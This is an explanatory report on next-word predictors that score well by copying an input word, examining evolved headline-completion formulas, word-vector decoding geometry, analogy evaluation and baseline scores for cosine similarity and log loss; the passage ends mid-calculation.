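# Next-word predictors that copy an input word instead of modelling language

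## What a next-word predictor does, and what it means to copy an input position

A next-word predictor is a program that takes the words of a text so far and returns either the word that should come next or a probability for each possible next word. Small ones suggest words to people typing messages and help people who cannot speak choose their next word from a menu. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are also next-word predictors. Their developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text.

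To continue a sentence well, a program seems to have to learn which kinds of word can follow which, what the sentence is about, and sometimes facts about the world. But it can earn a passable score much more simply, by repeating one of the words in its input. In 2020, researchers found that some of the formulas they had evolved to complete newspaper headlines repeated the headline's first word.

### Five words in, one word out

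In *Towards an evolutionary-based approach for natural language processing*, Manzoni, Jakobovic and colleagues (2020) gave a program the first five words of six-word headlines from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and compared its output with the sixth. For the headline "Greens renew call for tax review", the input is "Greens renew call for tax" and the target is "review". One of their better programs returned "changes".

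The predicted word is wrong, but a subeditor might well have written "Greens renew call for tax changes", or ended the headline with "reform" or "cuts". The first five words narrow the options but still leave several plausible endings, so most predictors return a probability distribution, which gives each word in the vocabulary its own probability. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook (2026), defines a language model as a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word.

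The headline programs were more limited. Each returned a single answer, so it could not indicate that "review" and "reform" were both plausible. The answer was a list of numbers, which the researchers then had to convert into a word.

### Words as lists of numbers

A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Words with similar meanings tend to occur near similar words, so we can learn something about a word by counting its neighbours. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a small example from Wikipedia, counting how often a word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer". The counts are 442, 8 and 2 for "cherry"; 5, 1683 and 1670 for "digital"; and 5, 3982 and 3325 for "information".

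To compare two such lists, researchers usually take the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths stops common words, which have large counts, from looking similar to everything. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

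In practice people rarely use raw counts. Word2vec, which Manzoni and colleagues used, produces much shorter vectors. It trains a classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from words drawn at random, then keeps the numbers the classifier has learned as the vectors. A program can do arithmetic on these vectors, but the result almost never equals the vector of an actual word. A last step, called decoding, therefore picks the word in the vocabulary whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

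### Two ways of getting a predictor

Good next-word predictors are trained rather than written by hand, usually by gradient training, which *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes for neural networks. The developer chooses the network's layout, and training sets its weights, the adjustable numbers that often run into the billions. At each point in a training text, the network produces a probability distribution over next words. The loss at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually comes next in the text, so a higher probability means a smaller loss. The training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the average loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole text. At every step the network receives the true preceding words, even where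 its own earlier guesses were wrong. This is called teacher forcing.

Genetic programming needs no gradients. It is a search that breeds programs, and Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, describe the basic loop:

1. Create a population of random programs.
2. Run each program and compute its fitness, a single number that measures how well it did.
3. Choose parents, with fitter programs more likely to be chosen.
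4. Make new programs by crossover, which puts a piece of one parent into a copy of another, and by mutation, which alters a piece at random.
5. Go back to step 2, until some program is good enough or the budget runs out.

The programs are usually trees. The leaves are inputs or constants, and the branching points are operations such as addition or multiplication. In the main case, the leaves are the vectors of the five input words, and a tree might add the first to the fourth and multiply the sum by the second. The smallest possible tree is a single leaf, which is a complete program that returns one of the input words.

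This search maximises fitness, just as gradient training minimises loss. Both fitness and loss are averages of a program's performance over many examples, and neither measures how the program arrived at its answers.

### Three scores

The way to judge a predictor is to test it on a held-out sample, which is text not used in training. Three scores matter for what follows, and they measure rather different things.

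Exact accuracy is the share of test items on which the predictor's top word is the true next word. It is easy to compute and understand, but it scores every wrong word zero, so a near miss such as "changes" counts the same as "refrigerator". *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) also points out that it does not measure the rest of the predicted distribution. The same study found that people were consistently worse at the task than even small language models of the time, such as GPT-2-large. Since people do know their language, modest accuracy does not by itself show that a predictor lacks knowledge of the language.

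Mean cosine similarity is the cosine similarity between the output vector and the vector of the true word, averaged over the test items. An output close to the true word's vector scores well even if it decodes to a different word. Manzoni and colleagues used this average as their fitness measure. They measured the output before decoding because decoding requires a comparison with every word in the vocabulary, for every example and every program. Measuring the decoded word instead can give different results.

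Log loss, the same quantity used in gradient training, is measured here on held-out text. It is the average of −log₂ p, in bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the true next word. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log loss, and one can read it roughly as the number of equally likely words the predictor is choosing among. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, because it gives a high probability to four of the five words.

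Log loss is the strictest of the three scores. If a predictor gives zero probability to a word that then occurs, the loss at that point is infinite and the predictor has no finite perplexity. A program that puts all its probability on one word therefore fails at its first miss. It has to spread at least a little probability over the rest of the vocabulary for this score to be useful. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary.

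### Copying a position, and other kinds of copying

A position copier is a predictor whose output is the word at one fixed input position, whatever the other words are. In symbols, for an input of k words,

f(w₁, …, wₖ) = wᵢ

for some i that stays the same for every input. With i = 1 the example headline becomes "Greens renew call for tax Greens". With i = 5 it becomes "Greens renew call for tax tax". For a predictor that returns probabilities, the matching condition is that wᵢ always receives the highest one.

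The definition concerns what comes out, and leaves open how the program computes it. An evolved formula can be long, mention all five input words and still decode to the first one every time. Real predictors also tend to have exceptions, so it helps to have a measure of degree. The copy rate for a position is the share of test items on which the output equals the word at that position. (If the same word stands at two positions in the input, a match counts for both, which is a small nuisance in practice.)

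In many other cases of copying, the words themselves determine which word is copied. Suppose an article mentions "Premier Napthine" in its opening paragraph, and the word "Premier" appears again much later. A sensible guess for the next word is "Napthine". The rule is to find an earlier stretch of text that matches the most recent words and repeat what followed it. If an extra sentence is added at the start of the article, this rule still returns "Napthine", but a program that repeats the first word now returns something else.

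*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reproducing a whole text. To produce the nth word, a position-based method fetches the nth word of the input. A context-based method finds its place by matching the last few words against the input. This can fail when the input repeats itself, because several places then match equally well. Language models seem to mix the two methods, since their copying gets worse both as texts grow longer and as they grow more repetitive.

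A language model can use position without being a position copier. Suppose a model is given the text "Ann ordered tea, Bob ordered soup" and asked what Bob ordered. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three ways the model might find "soup". It might identify Bob's pair as the second and fetch the item from the second pair (positional), look for the pair that contains Bob (lexical), or follow a stored pointer to "soup" itself (reflexive). In the positional route, the place depends on the question, so a question about Ann would lead to "tea", whereas a position copier uses the same place whatever the question. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) estimates how often a model takes each route, and treats reliance on position as a matter of degree.

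Some crude rules use surface cues instead of copying. A surface cue is an easily read feature of the input that correlates with the right answer without determining it. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys such cues in language models, including particular words, overlap between two passages, the position of the answer and writing style. A headline predictor that returned "rates" whenever "tax" appeared anywhere in the input would be using a particular word as its cue. Its copy rate would be close to zero, but it would still be ignoring most of the headline. A low copy rate therefore shows that a predictor rarely copies, but doesn't rule out other crude rules.

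Faults of this kind are often called shortcuts or specification gaming. A shortcut is a learned rule that works well on data like the training data but fails when a cue it relies on is no longer correlated with the correct answer. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without producing the outcome the designers wanted.

### What counts as modelling language

In this report, a predictor models language to the extent that its predicted distribution changes with every input word that changes the true distribution of the next word, and by about the right amount. A tester can check this definition, and it is stricter than the textbook one, which requires only a probability for each possible next word. The textbook definition is too broad to help here because it counts a position copier that returns probabilities as a language model.

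An invented case shows why the amount matters. Suppose that only two endings are possible, "reform" and "control". After "Greens renew call for tax" the next word is "reform" nine times in ten. After "Greens renew call for gun" it is "control" nine times in ten. The two inputs are equally common. Here is the average log loss of four predictors:

| Predictor | Probability it gives the likelier ending | Average log loss (bits) |
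|---|---|---|
| Ignores the fifth word | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Responds too weakly | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Responds too strongly | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Matches the true distribution | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The last figure is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the lowest average log loss any predictor can achieve. It isn't zero because the next word really is uncertain. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the gap between a model's average log loss and this entropy measures how accurate the model is. Exact accuracy would miss most of the differences in log loss, because the last three predictors in the table all pick the more likely ending and score 90 percent.

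Each headline in real text has only one ending, so the true distribution of next words is unknown, and so is the floor. One can estimate the distribution by giving many people the same opening words and treating the share who continue with a given word as that word's probability. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) uses this method to compare people with language models. A predictor that returns only one word needs a weaker test, which is whether its output changes when a change in the input makes some other word much more likely.

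Few predictors pass completely. Jurafsky and Martin compare three simple models on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Perplexity is 962 for the model that ignores the preceding words, 170 for the one that uses only the last word, and 109 for the one that uses the last two. Each extra word of context clearly improves the predictions, but none of the models uses anything further back. The second and third models still model language, though poorly, because they respond in roughly the right way to the words they use.

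A position copier fails the test differently. If it repeats the first word, its output stays the same when "tax" becomes "gun", which should matter a great deal, but changes completely when "Greens" becomes "Democrats", which should matter little. If it repeats the fifth word, its output does change when "tax" becomes "gun", but only from "tax" to "gun", and neither word is a likely ending.

Someone who has a trained or evolved predictor usually starts with much less than this, only a score and perhaps a few dozen outputs. They have to judge from these whether the predictor got its score by using the words that bear on what comes next or by copying whatever word was in one particular input position.

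## The evolved headline predictor that repeated the first word

Manzoni and colleagues wanted to know whether genetic programming could predict the next word at all. Neural networks already dominated the task, and nobody had made a serious attempt at it with evolved programs. The approach appealed partly because people can read an evolved formula, whereas a neural network's weights are hard to interpret. The researchers published their best formulas, so anyone can work out what they do to a headline and compare that with the reported behaviour. The two do not match quite as closely as one would expect.

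### How the researchers evolved the formulas

The headlines came from a public collection covering 2003 to 2019. The researchers kept the 267,292 headlines that had exactly six words. They ran word2vec on the whole collection six times, to get word vectors with 10, 15, 20, 25, 50 and 100 dimensions (numbers per vector). Even 100 is at the low end of what people normally use. They kept every word in the vocabulary, including words that occur only once, and accepted that the rarest words would get poor vectors.

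A formula could add, subtract, multiply or divide vectors, square them, or take their square root. Each operation works component by component, so multiplying two vectors means multiplying their first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on. After every operation the program rescales the result to length 1, which changes how much each word counts in the final answer.

Each run kept a population of 500 formulas. The program repeatedly drew three of them, crossed the two fitter ones, sometimes mutated the child, and replaced the least fit with it. No formula's tree could be more than five levels deep, and a run ended after 100,000 fitness evaluations. The researchers did 30 runs for each of the six dimensions, each on its own random training set of 2,672 headlines, 1% of the total.

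Fitness was the average cosine similarity described earlier, which the program took on the raw output vector to save the cost of decoding.

Santana (2017), in *Reproducing and learning new algebraic operations on word embeddings using genetic programming*, had already used decoding during evolution, despite the computation it required. The study evolved formulas to answer questions such as "boy is to girl as sons is to what?", and a formula scored a point only if the word nearest to its output was the right answer. To reduce the computation, Santana searched only the 30,000 most frequent of 71,291 words, tested each formula on a random fifth of the training questions, and stopped early when a formula was clearly hopeless. Under that rule, a formula gets no point for an output that decodes to one of the question's own words, unless the search excludes those words. Evolution in the headline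 study did not penalize a formula whose output would later decode to a word already in the headline.

### Fifty headlines

In every dimension, the best evolved formula had higher fitness than the best formula in the initial random population. It also beat a random predictor, which was the highest-scoring of 500 sets of random output vectors. Fitness was higher in lower dimensions.

The researchers suspected overfitting. A small tree might fit the quirks of 2,672 headlines more easily in 10 dimensions than in 100, in which case the low-dimensional formulas should do worse on other headlines. To check, they used the best formulas to complete a random sample of 50 headlines.

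In 50 and 100 dimensions, the formulas completed each headline by repeating one of its five input words, "almost always the first one". In 10 to 25 dimensions, they also missed the true sixth word, but they supplied new words, and some of the resulting headlines were plausible. The 30 runs in each dimension usually produced the same word for each headline, so the repetition was not due to one unlucky run.

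The researchers then compared the evolved formulas' fitness with that of two trivial predictors, one that always repeats the first word and one that always repeats the fifth. The best formulas' fitness was close to the first-word predictor's in 100 dimensions, but clearly higher in the lower dimensions. The researchers took the similarity in 100 dimensions as further evidence that those formulas had learned to repeat the first word.

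That evidence is weaker than it looks. Two predictors can have the same average cosine similarity and still give different outputs on most headlines. The fitness also describes the raw vector, and a raw vector that blends several words can score about as well as the first word's own vector. The direct evidence for copying is the 50 completions, but the researchers did not publish a copy rate for them, and a sample of 50 would give only a rough estimate.

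### Ten thousand headlines

In a larger test, the researchers applied the fittest formula from the 30 runs in each dimension to 10,000 random headlines. This time they decoded the output and measured the cosine similarity between the decoded word and the true one. In 10 dimensions the median was about 0.5. The formulas for 50 and 100 dimensions scored lower.

The published completions in 10 dimensions include "Aerial footage of flooded Townsville houses", where the original ended in "homes"; "Napthine to launch new Portland rail", where it ended in "marina"; and "Petition urges probe into abattoir maintenance", where it ended in "closure". Only three of the ten completions use a synonym of the true word, but all ten could pass as headlines. The researchers point out that "tax" led to "changes" in one headline and "bureaucracy" in another, so the formula does not respond to the last word alone.

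The researchers picked these examples from completions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, well above the median. A median of 0.5 is also less impressive in 10 dimensions than in 100, because about 6 percent of random directions in 10 dimensions have a cosine above 0.5 with any given vector, and practically none do in 100. Manzoni and colleagues accept that geometry explains part of the difference between dimensions, since the fitness of the trivial predictors also rises as the dimension falls.

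The paper doesn't say whether the test samples excluded training headlines. This probably matters little for the formulas, because each one evolved on about 1 percent of the headlines, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 100 that it had trained on. The word vectors are more of a concern, because the researchers ran word2vec on every headline, including the test headlines, before the evolution started. If a word occurs in only one headline, its vector comes entirely from its neighbours in that headline, which could make it somewhat easier to predict from those neighbours.

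Manzoni and colleagues conclude from their comparisons with random and trivial predictors that genetic programming "is actually learning a model of the language represented by the dataset". This is hard to accept for the formulas in 50 and 100 dimensions, given what the researchers saw in the 50 completions. Even for 10 dimensions, whether the conclusion holds depends on how those plausible endings were produced.

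### A formula with all five words in it

The best formula for 100 dimensions is as follows, with the words numbered from one to five and the rescaling left out:

((((w₁ + w₄²) + w₂²) + (w₃ + w₂)) + ((((w₅ + w₁) + w₄) + w₂²) − w₅(w₂ − w₅)))

The evolved formula uses every word of the input, so the formula alone doesn't suggest that the predictor copies a word by position. If the predictor still returns the first word nearly every time, the cause must be in how the formula's output is turned into the printed headline.

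The best formula for 10 dimensions is no more complicated. Both formulas have 27 parts, counting inputs and operations, and both mostly add the five words together. So size doesn't explain why one produced "Townsville houses" and the other repeated a word.

Leave out the squares and products in the 100-dimensional formula, and ignore the rescaling for now. What remains is

2w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅

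The evolved predictor sums the five words, counting the first twice. It is simple enough to show how decoding can turn a mixture of words into a copy of one of them.

### How decoding turns a sum into a copy

The numbers from here up to the discussion of word analogies are this report's own calculations unless the text names a source.

If the five word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the squared length of the sum is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, so its length is 2.83. Its cosine with the first word is 2/2.83, or 0.71, and its cosine with each of the other four is 0.35. These figures are the same in any space with at least five dimensions.

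Decoding therefore returns the first word if no other word in the vocabulary has a cosine above 0.71. How likely that is depends strongly on the dimension.

We can estimate it by treating the rest of the vocabulary as random directions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact probability density of the angle θ between two random directions in p dimensions:

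h(θ) = Γ(p/2) / (√π Γ((p−1)/2)) · (sin θ)^(p−2)

The fraction in front, which uses the gamma function Γ, only makes the total probability equal 1. The power of sin θ determines how likely each angle is relative to the others. At 90 degrees the sine is 1, so any power of it is also 1. At 60 degrees the sine is 0.87. In 10 dimensions it is raised to the eighth power, which gives about 0.32, so angles near 60 degrees are fairly common. In 100 dimensions it is raised to the 98th power, which gives less than one in a million. In high dimensions, almost all random directions are therefore nearly perpendicular to each other.

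From this density one can calculate how close the nearest of 100,000 random words is likely to come to the sum.

| Dimensions | Cosine of the closest random word | Cosine of the first word | The sum decodes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.71 | another word |
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.71 | another word, narrowly |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.71 | the first word |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.71 | the first word |

The same sum of word vectors gives a new word in 10 dimensions but a copy of the first word in 100. With 100,000 words in 10 dimensions, some word lies within about 20 degrees of any vector. In 100 dimensions, the space around the sum is nearly empty, so the closest words are the ones that went into the sum.

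The change comes between 25 and 50 dimensions, where Manzoni and colleagues also saw their formulas start to repeat input words. The match is encouraging but partly luck, because different weights would move the change. If all five words counted equally, each would have a cosine of 0.45 with the sum, and an input word would be closer to the sum than the random words in 100 dimensions but not in 50.

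This may explain why genetic programming seemed to prefer low dimensions, a question the researchers left open. A formula that averages the words of a headline produces a vector in the region of its topic. In 10 dimensions the decoder picks another word from that region, which may look like a sensible ending, whereas in 100 dimensions it picks one of the words that were averaged. The plausible completions and the repeated words could therefore come from much the same formula, and perhaps the low-dimensional formulas were no better at modelling headlines.

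Real word vectors, however, are not random directions. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, averaged real word vectors and tried to recover the original words from the result. The average of two words was almost always nearer to those two than to any other word, but looking up the nearest neighbours quickly failed for averages of more than a few words. With 100,000 words in 300 dimensions, it recovered only two.

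If word vectors pointed in random directions, all five words of an equal sum should be easy to recover in 300 dimensions, because each would have a cosine of 0.45 with the sum, while the closest of 100,000 random words would have a cosine of about 0.24. Real vocabularies are harder because related words lie close together. Summers-Stay and colleagues note that the average of "astronomer" and "physicist" typically lies close to "astrophysicist", which is a much stronger competitor than a random word. Copying is easier than recovering all the input words, since only one of them has to rank first, but the table still makes copying look more certain than it would be with real headlines. The general trend does hold for real vectors, since Summers-Stay and colleagues, using a more powerful recovery method, could recover more words when the dimension was higher or the vocabulary smaller.

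### What happens with the published formula

Rescaling makes a word deep inside the tree count for less than a word near the top. When the program adds two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the sum has length 1.41. Rescaling the sum back to length 1 multiplies each of the two vectors by 0.71, and a deep word goes through this several times on its way up.

In the 100-dimensional formula, the second and third words are added to each other first, and their sum then passes through one more rescaling before the two halves of the tree meet. Each ends up with a weight of 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.50. The first word enters in two places, both deeper in the tree. It contributes 0.32 by one route and 0.23 by the other, which makes 0.55. The fourth word has a weight of 0.32 and the fifth 0.23. (These weights also allow for some overlap between the squared terms, on the assumption that the components of the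 word vectors are roughly normally distributed.)

So the first word still counts most, but only just. It no longer counts double.

If we consider only this weighted sum, the output has a cosine of 0.56 with the first word and 0.51 with the second and third. All three are above 0.41, the figure for the closest random word, so the output should decode to an input word. However, the cosine between two random directions in 100 dimensions typically differs from 0 by about 0.1 in either direction, and chance overlaps of that size between the words of a headline would often put the second or third word ahead. The weights alone therefore do not explain why the formula would "almost always" return the first.

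The squares and products account for about two thirds of the squared length of the output. Including them lowers the cosine with the first word to about 0.32, and with the second and third to about 0.29. These are all below 0.41, so by this calculation an unrelated word could easily score higher than all three.

It is also odd that the researchers do not report the formula returning the same few words again and again, because its squared terms pull the output in roughly the same direction for every headline. Squaring a word vector leaves it with no negative entries, and all vectors without negative entries point in roughly the same direction.

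The formula for 50 dimensions is closer to the observed behaviour. Its weights for the five input words are 1.03, 0.48, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.88. With the squares and products included, the output has a cosine of about 0.55 with the first word and 0.56 with the closest random word. These values are too close to tell which word would be predicted, but the first word has a clearer lead over the other four input words.

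The geometry makes it plausible that a formula with five words in it copies an input word once a decoder is attached, but it does not prove that the published formula does. The assumptions are rough. The words of a real headline are related, so their vectors overlap more than random ones do, and the components of real vectors may be far from normally distributed. Either could raise or lower the first word's cosine.

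### The measurement that would settle it

A direct test would be to run the 100-dimensional formula on several thousand headlines not used to evolve it, decode each output, and calculate how often it copies the word in each of the five positions. It would also help to record the margin between the top two candidate words, because if the margin is small, a slightly different vocabulary could change the result.

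A second run without the formula's squares and products would test the explanation above. If the formula still repeats the first word as often, the weighted sum is enough to cause the copying. If it stops, the squared terms have an effect that the rough calculation misses.

Most of what this requires is available. Manzoni and colleagues give a permanent identifier for the headline collection and list their word2vec settings. The difficulty is the vectors. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so a new run produces vectors whose axes are oriented differently. This doesn't affect sums of vectors, because rotating all the vectors together leaves the angles between them unchanged, but it does affect squaring component by component, which depends on where the axes lie. The published formula might therefore behave differently with new vectors. Without the original ones, a tester would have to try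 several new sets, and preferably evolve new formulas for each.

### Word analogies return their inputs too

The same thing had already happened in a better-known use of word vectors, completing word analogies such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to …". The usual method takes the vector for "debugging", subtracts "debug", adds "scream", and looks up the nearest word, which should be "screaming". The method's success has long been a standard argument that word vectors capture regularities of language.

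Most accounts omit that the lookup normally excludes the three words in the question. When Linzen (2016) put them back in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the third word of the question ("scream") in 93 percent of cases and the second ("debugging") in another 5 percent, so without the exclusion the method is very nearly a position copier.

In *Abelian Neural Networks*, Abe, Maehara and Sato (2021) found that accuracy on the most widely used set of analogies dropped from 73.59 to 20.64 percent when the lookup could return words from the question. On part of a second, harder set, it dropped from 26.07 to 5.34 percent. They attributed the drop to the arithmetic, whose result is likely to lie close to one of the input words, "especially in a high dimensional space". This agrees with the calculation for headlines, but they did not test it by varying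 the dimension.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, work out when this happens. Write a and a* for the first pair of words, and b and b* for the second, where b* is the right answer. The method starts at b and adds the offset a* − a. For vectors of length 1, the result is closer to b* than to b only if

(a* − a) · (b* − b) > 1 − b · b*

The left side measures how much the two offsets point in the same direction, and the right side measures how far apart b and b* are. The borrowed offset therefore has to move b more than halfway towards b*. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5.

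In practice it is usually lower. Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.295 between the offsets of different word pairs for grammatical endings such as plurals and past tenses, and 0.031 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms. The offset moves the vector, often a long way, but mostly not towards the right answer or any other word, so b remains the nearest. With word2vec vectors, accuracy on grammatical endings was 68.6 percent when the lookup excluded the input words and 9.9 percent when it did not.

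Encyclopedic relations, which include countries and their languages or things and their colours, were an exception to this pattern. Their two scores were almost the same, 19.8 and 20.3 percent, probably because the right answer is sometimes in the question. For example, if people in the first country in the question speak Spanish, people in the second may too.

Word vectors still contain information about the relation, even though the arithmetic and the lookup mostly failed to turn it into the right word. In a different test, Fournier and colleagues compared the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs. For grammatical endings in particular, the offsets of true pairs were clearly more alike.

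### Excluding the input words hides the problem

Excluding the words of the question is reasonable if the aim is to solve analogies. As Linzen remarks, a person who understood the task would also rule them out. But a solver with this rule can answer correctly without finding the relation between the words. Linzen tested a method that ignores the first pair and returns the word nearest to b, with the input words excluded. It was right for 70 percent of the plurals, because a plural is often the nearest neighbour of its singular. Even a method that moved in the opposite direction from the offset was right for 45 percent of them.

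People have also drawn mistaken conclusions from the outputs. In a famous example, word vectors complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", which many writers have cited as evidence of bias. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the query without excluding the input words, and the answer was "computer programmer". Similarly, "he is to doctor as she is to" gave "nurse" with the exclusion and "doctor" without it. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, but they object that the original software could not have returned "doctor", so its failure to do so is not evidence of bias.

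The same fix would hide the headline predictor's fault without correcting it. If the decoder were not allowed to return any of the five input words, every copy rate would be zero. But the formula would still produce the same vector, and the decoder would return the nearest word outside the input. If that vector lies close to the first word, the output would probably be one of the first word's neighbours. "Greens renew call for tax" might then end with the name of another political party, and so might any other headline that begins with "Greens".

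This would be harder to notice than plain repetition, and we would learn no more from it about the language of headlines. Abe and colleagues instead changed the function that produces the vector. They trained a neural network to transform the result of the analogy arithmetic, and accuracy on the harder set rose from 5.34 to 20.82 percent with the input words still allowed. Anyone measuring how often a predictor copies should therefore first check whether its decoder excludes the input words, and turn that exclusion off if it does.

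## Calculating what a copier would score

A predictor's score means little until we know what a trivial predictor, a rule that has learned nothing about language, would score on the same text. Two such rules are "repeat the first word" and "always answer 'police'". We can usually calculate their scores from the test items alone, and some are surprisingly high.

Exact accuracy is easy to calculate. For a predictor that copies the word at position i, it is the share of test items whose next word equals wᵢ. If the sixth word repeats the first in 12 of 1,000 test headlines, a predictor that copies the first word to predict the sixth scores 1.2 percent. A predictor that always gives the same word scores that word's share of the targets, so the highest-scoring choice is the most common target.

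Accuracy would not have helped much in the headline study, though. Six-word headlines seldom repeat a word, so a copier would score close to zero. But the formulas for 10 to 25 dimensions, which did not copy, also missed the true word in all 50 headlines of the small sample. Cosine similarity can separate predictors that all miss the true word, but trivial predictors such as copiers score much further from zero on it.

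### Cosine similarity rewards vague answers

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined several sets of word vectors and found that the vectors in each set share a large common part, so they do not spread evenly around zero. The length of this common part was roughly a sixth to a half of the average length of a word vector. An answer that points in this common direction gets some credit on every headline.

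Suppose every word vector has length 1 and, for now, that the words of a headline are unrelated to one another. Let μ be the average of all the word vectors and m its length. Each word vector is then μ plus its own deviation, and the deviations average to zero.

If the predictor copies an input word, its cosine with the target is the dot product of two vectors, each the sum of μ and a deviation. The terms with deviations average to zero, which leaves μ · μ, or m². If the predictor always returns the direction of μ, its average cosine with the target is m. Since m is less than 1, this constant prediction scores higher than copying. Copying scores lower because the copied word includes its own deviation, which doesn't help predict a different word.

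Averaging the input words falls between the two. The average of k word vectors still has a product of m² with the target, but it is shorter than 1, because the deviations partly cancel. Its squared length is about m² + (1 − m²)/k. The cosine divides by the length, so the score is approximately

m² / √(m² + (1 − m²)/k)

With five input words, the scores are as follows.

| Predictor | m = 0.25 | m = 0.50 |
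|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy of one input word | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five input words | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Words in a real headline tend to be about the same thing, which raises the scores for copying and averaging. Let q be the average cosine between two words of the same headline. Copying then scores q, and averaging k words scores about q / √(1/k + (1 − 1/k)q). If m is 0.50 and q is 0.35, copying scores 0.35, the constant still scores 0.50 and the average scores 0.51. Averaging therefore still scores higher than copying, and can score higher than the constant, using only the fact that the words are related.

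For a particular data set, m is the length of the average of the true next words' vectors, after each vector is rescaled to length 1. This is exactly the best score that any constant prediction can get on those items, however the vectors are distributed.

### Two yardsticks the headline study lacked

Manzoni and colleagues claimed that the formulas had learned a model of the language. They based this claim on comparisons with random vectors, the first-word predictor and the last-word predictor, but did not compare the formulas with a constant or with the plain average of the five words.

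Random vectors are a very weak baseline. If they are equally likely to point in any direction, their average cosine over 2,672 headlines is close to zero, and even the best of 500 sets should reach only about 0.02 in 10 dimensions. Any formula whose output leans towards the common direction will score well above that.

The two copiers are a better test, but they are still too easy to beat. The published formulas are mostly sums of all five input words, and a sum points in the same direction as an average. By the calculation above, such a sum should beat both copiers without using any information about which words can follow which.

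The researchers also found that the fitness of the evolved formulas rose more than that of the trivial predictors as the dimension fell. They took this as a sign that evolved formulas can manipulate low-dimensional spaces more easily. But an average would show the same pattern if word vectors are more similar to each other in fewer dimensions. When m rises from 0.25 to 0.50 in the table, the copier's score rises by 0.19 and the average's by 0.27.

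The formulas may still have learned something. They might also beat the constant and the average, which anyone with the original vectors could check in a few minutes. Until someone does, the formulas' lead over the two copiers doesn't support the claim.

Researchers in biology have run into the same problem with much larger models, which predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes when an experimenter alters one gene. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, compared three established models with a constant, the average profile of all the altered cells in the training data. On a common measure, the correlation between predicted and actual changes across all genes, the constant beat the models on all ten data sets. On a measure limited to the 20 most affected genes, one of the models beat the constant in some data sets. For pairs of genes where the training data included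 neither gene's alteration on its own, a similar average beat the best model by 11 percent. The explanation is again that many alterations shift the cell in a similar direction, which Viñas Torné and colleagues measured with cosine similarity. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on a similar task, and none of them outperformed deliberately simple predictors.

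One remedy is to subtract the common part from every vector before taking the cosine, so that a constant scores about zero. Mu and Viswanath did this and also removed the few directions along which the vectors vary most, since those also dominate the comparison. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) provides a quick check for such directions. Across 19 programs that turn sentences into vectors, cosine did worst relative to other simple measures when a single dimension held an unusually large share of the variance. Removing the dominant directions restored most of the lost performance.

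### Cosine scores from different dimensions

The headline study compared fitness across spaces of 10 to 100 dimensions, and its highest scores came from the smallest. A given cosine is much easier to reach by chance in 10 dimensions than in 100. For random directions in d dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.32 in 10 dimensions and 0.10 in 100. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets this out for a space of 768 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.036.

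Whether an output with a given cosine decodes to the true next word depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose the cosine is 0.5 and the vocabulary has 100,000 words in random directions. In 100 dimensions the output would probably decode to the true word, but in 10 dimensions about 6,000 other words would be closer to the output than the true word is.

Averaging over many headlines brings the score of random vectors to zero in every dimension, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because word2vec learns each set of vectors separately and m and q can still differ between spaces. Vectors with only ten numbers per word also have less room to separate words that occur in similar contexts. A fair comparison therefore either measures each predictor against the trivial predictors in its own space or replaces the cosine with the rank of the true word among all the candidates.

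### Log loss lets copying survive in a mixture

A pure copier's log loss becomes infinite at its first miss. But a predictor can score well by putting some of its probability on the copied word and spreading the rest over the vocabulary.

Take a vocabulary of 10,000 equally likely words, and suppose that the word in some input position turns out to be the next word 10 percent of the time. Without copying, the best possible perplexity is 10,000. If the predictor gives the copied word a probability p and divides the rest equally among the other 9,999 words, its average log loss in bits is

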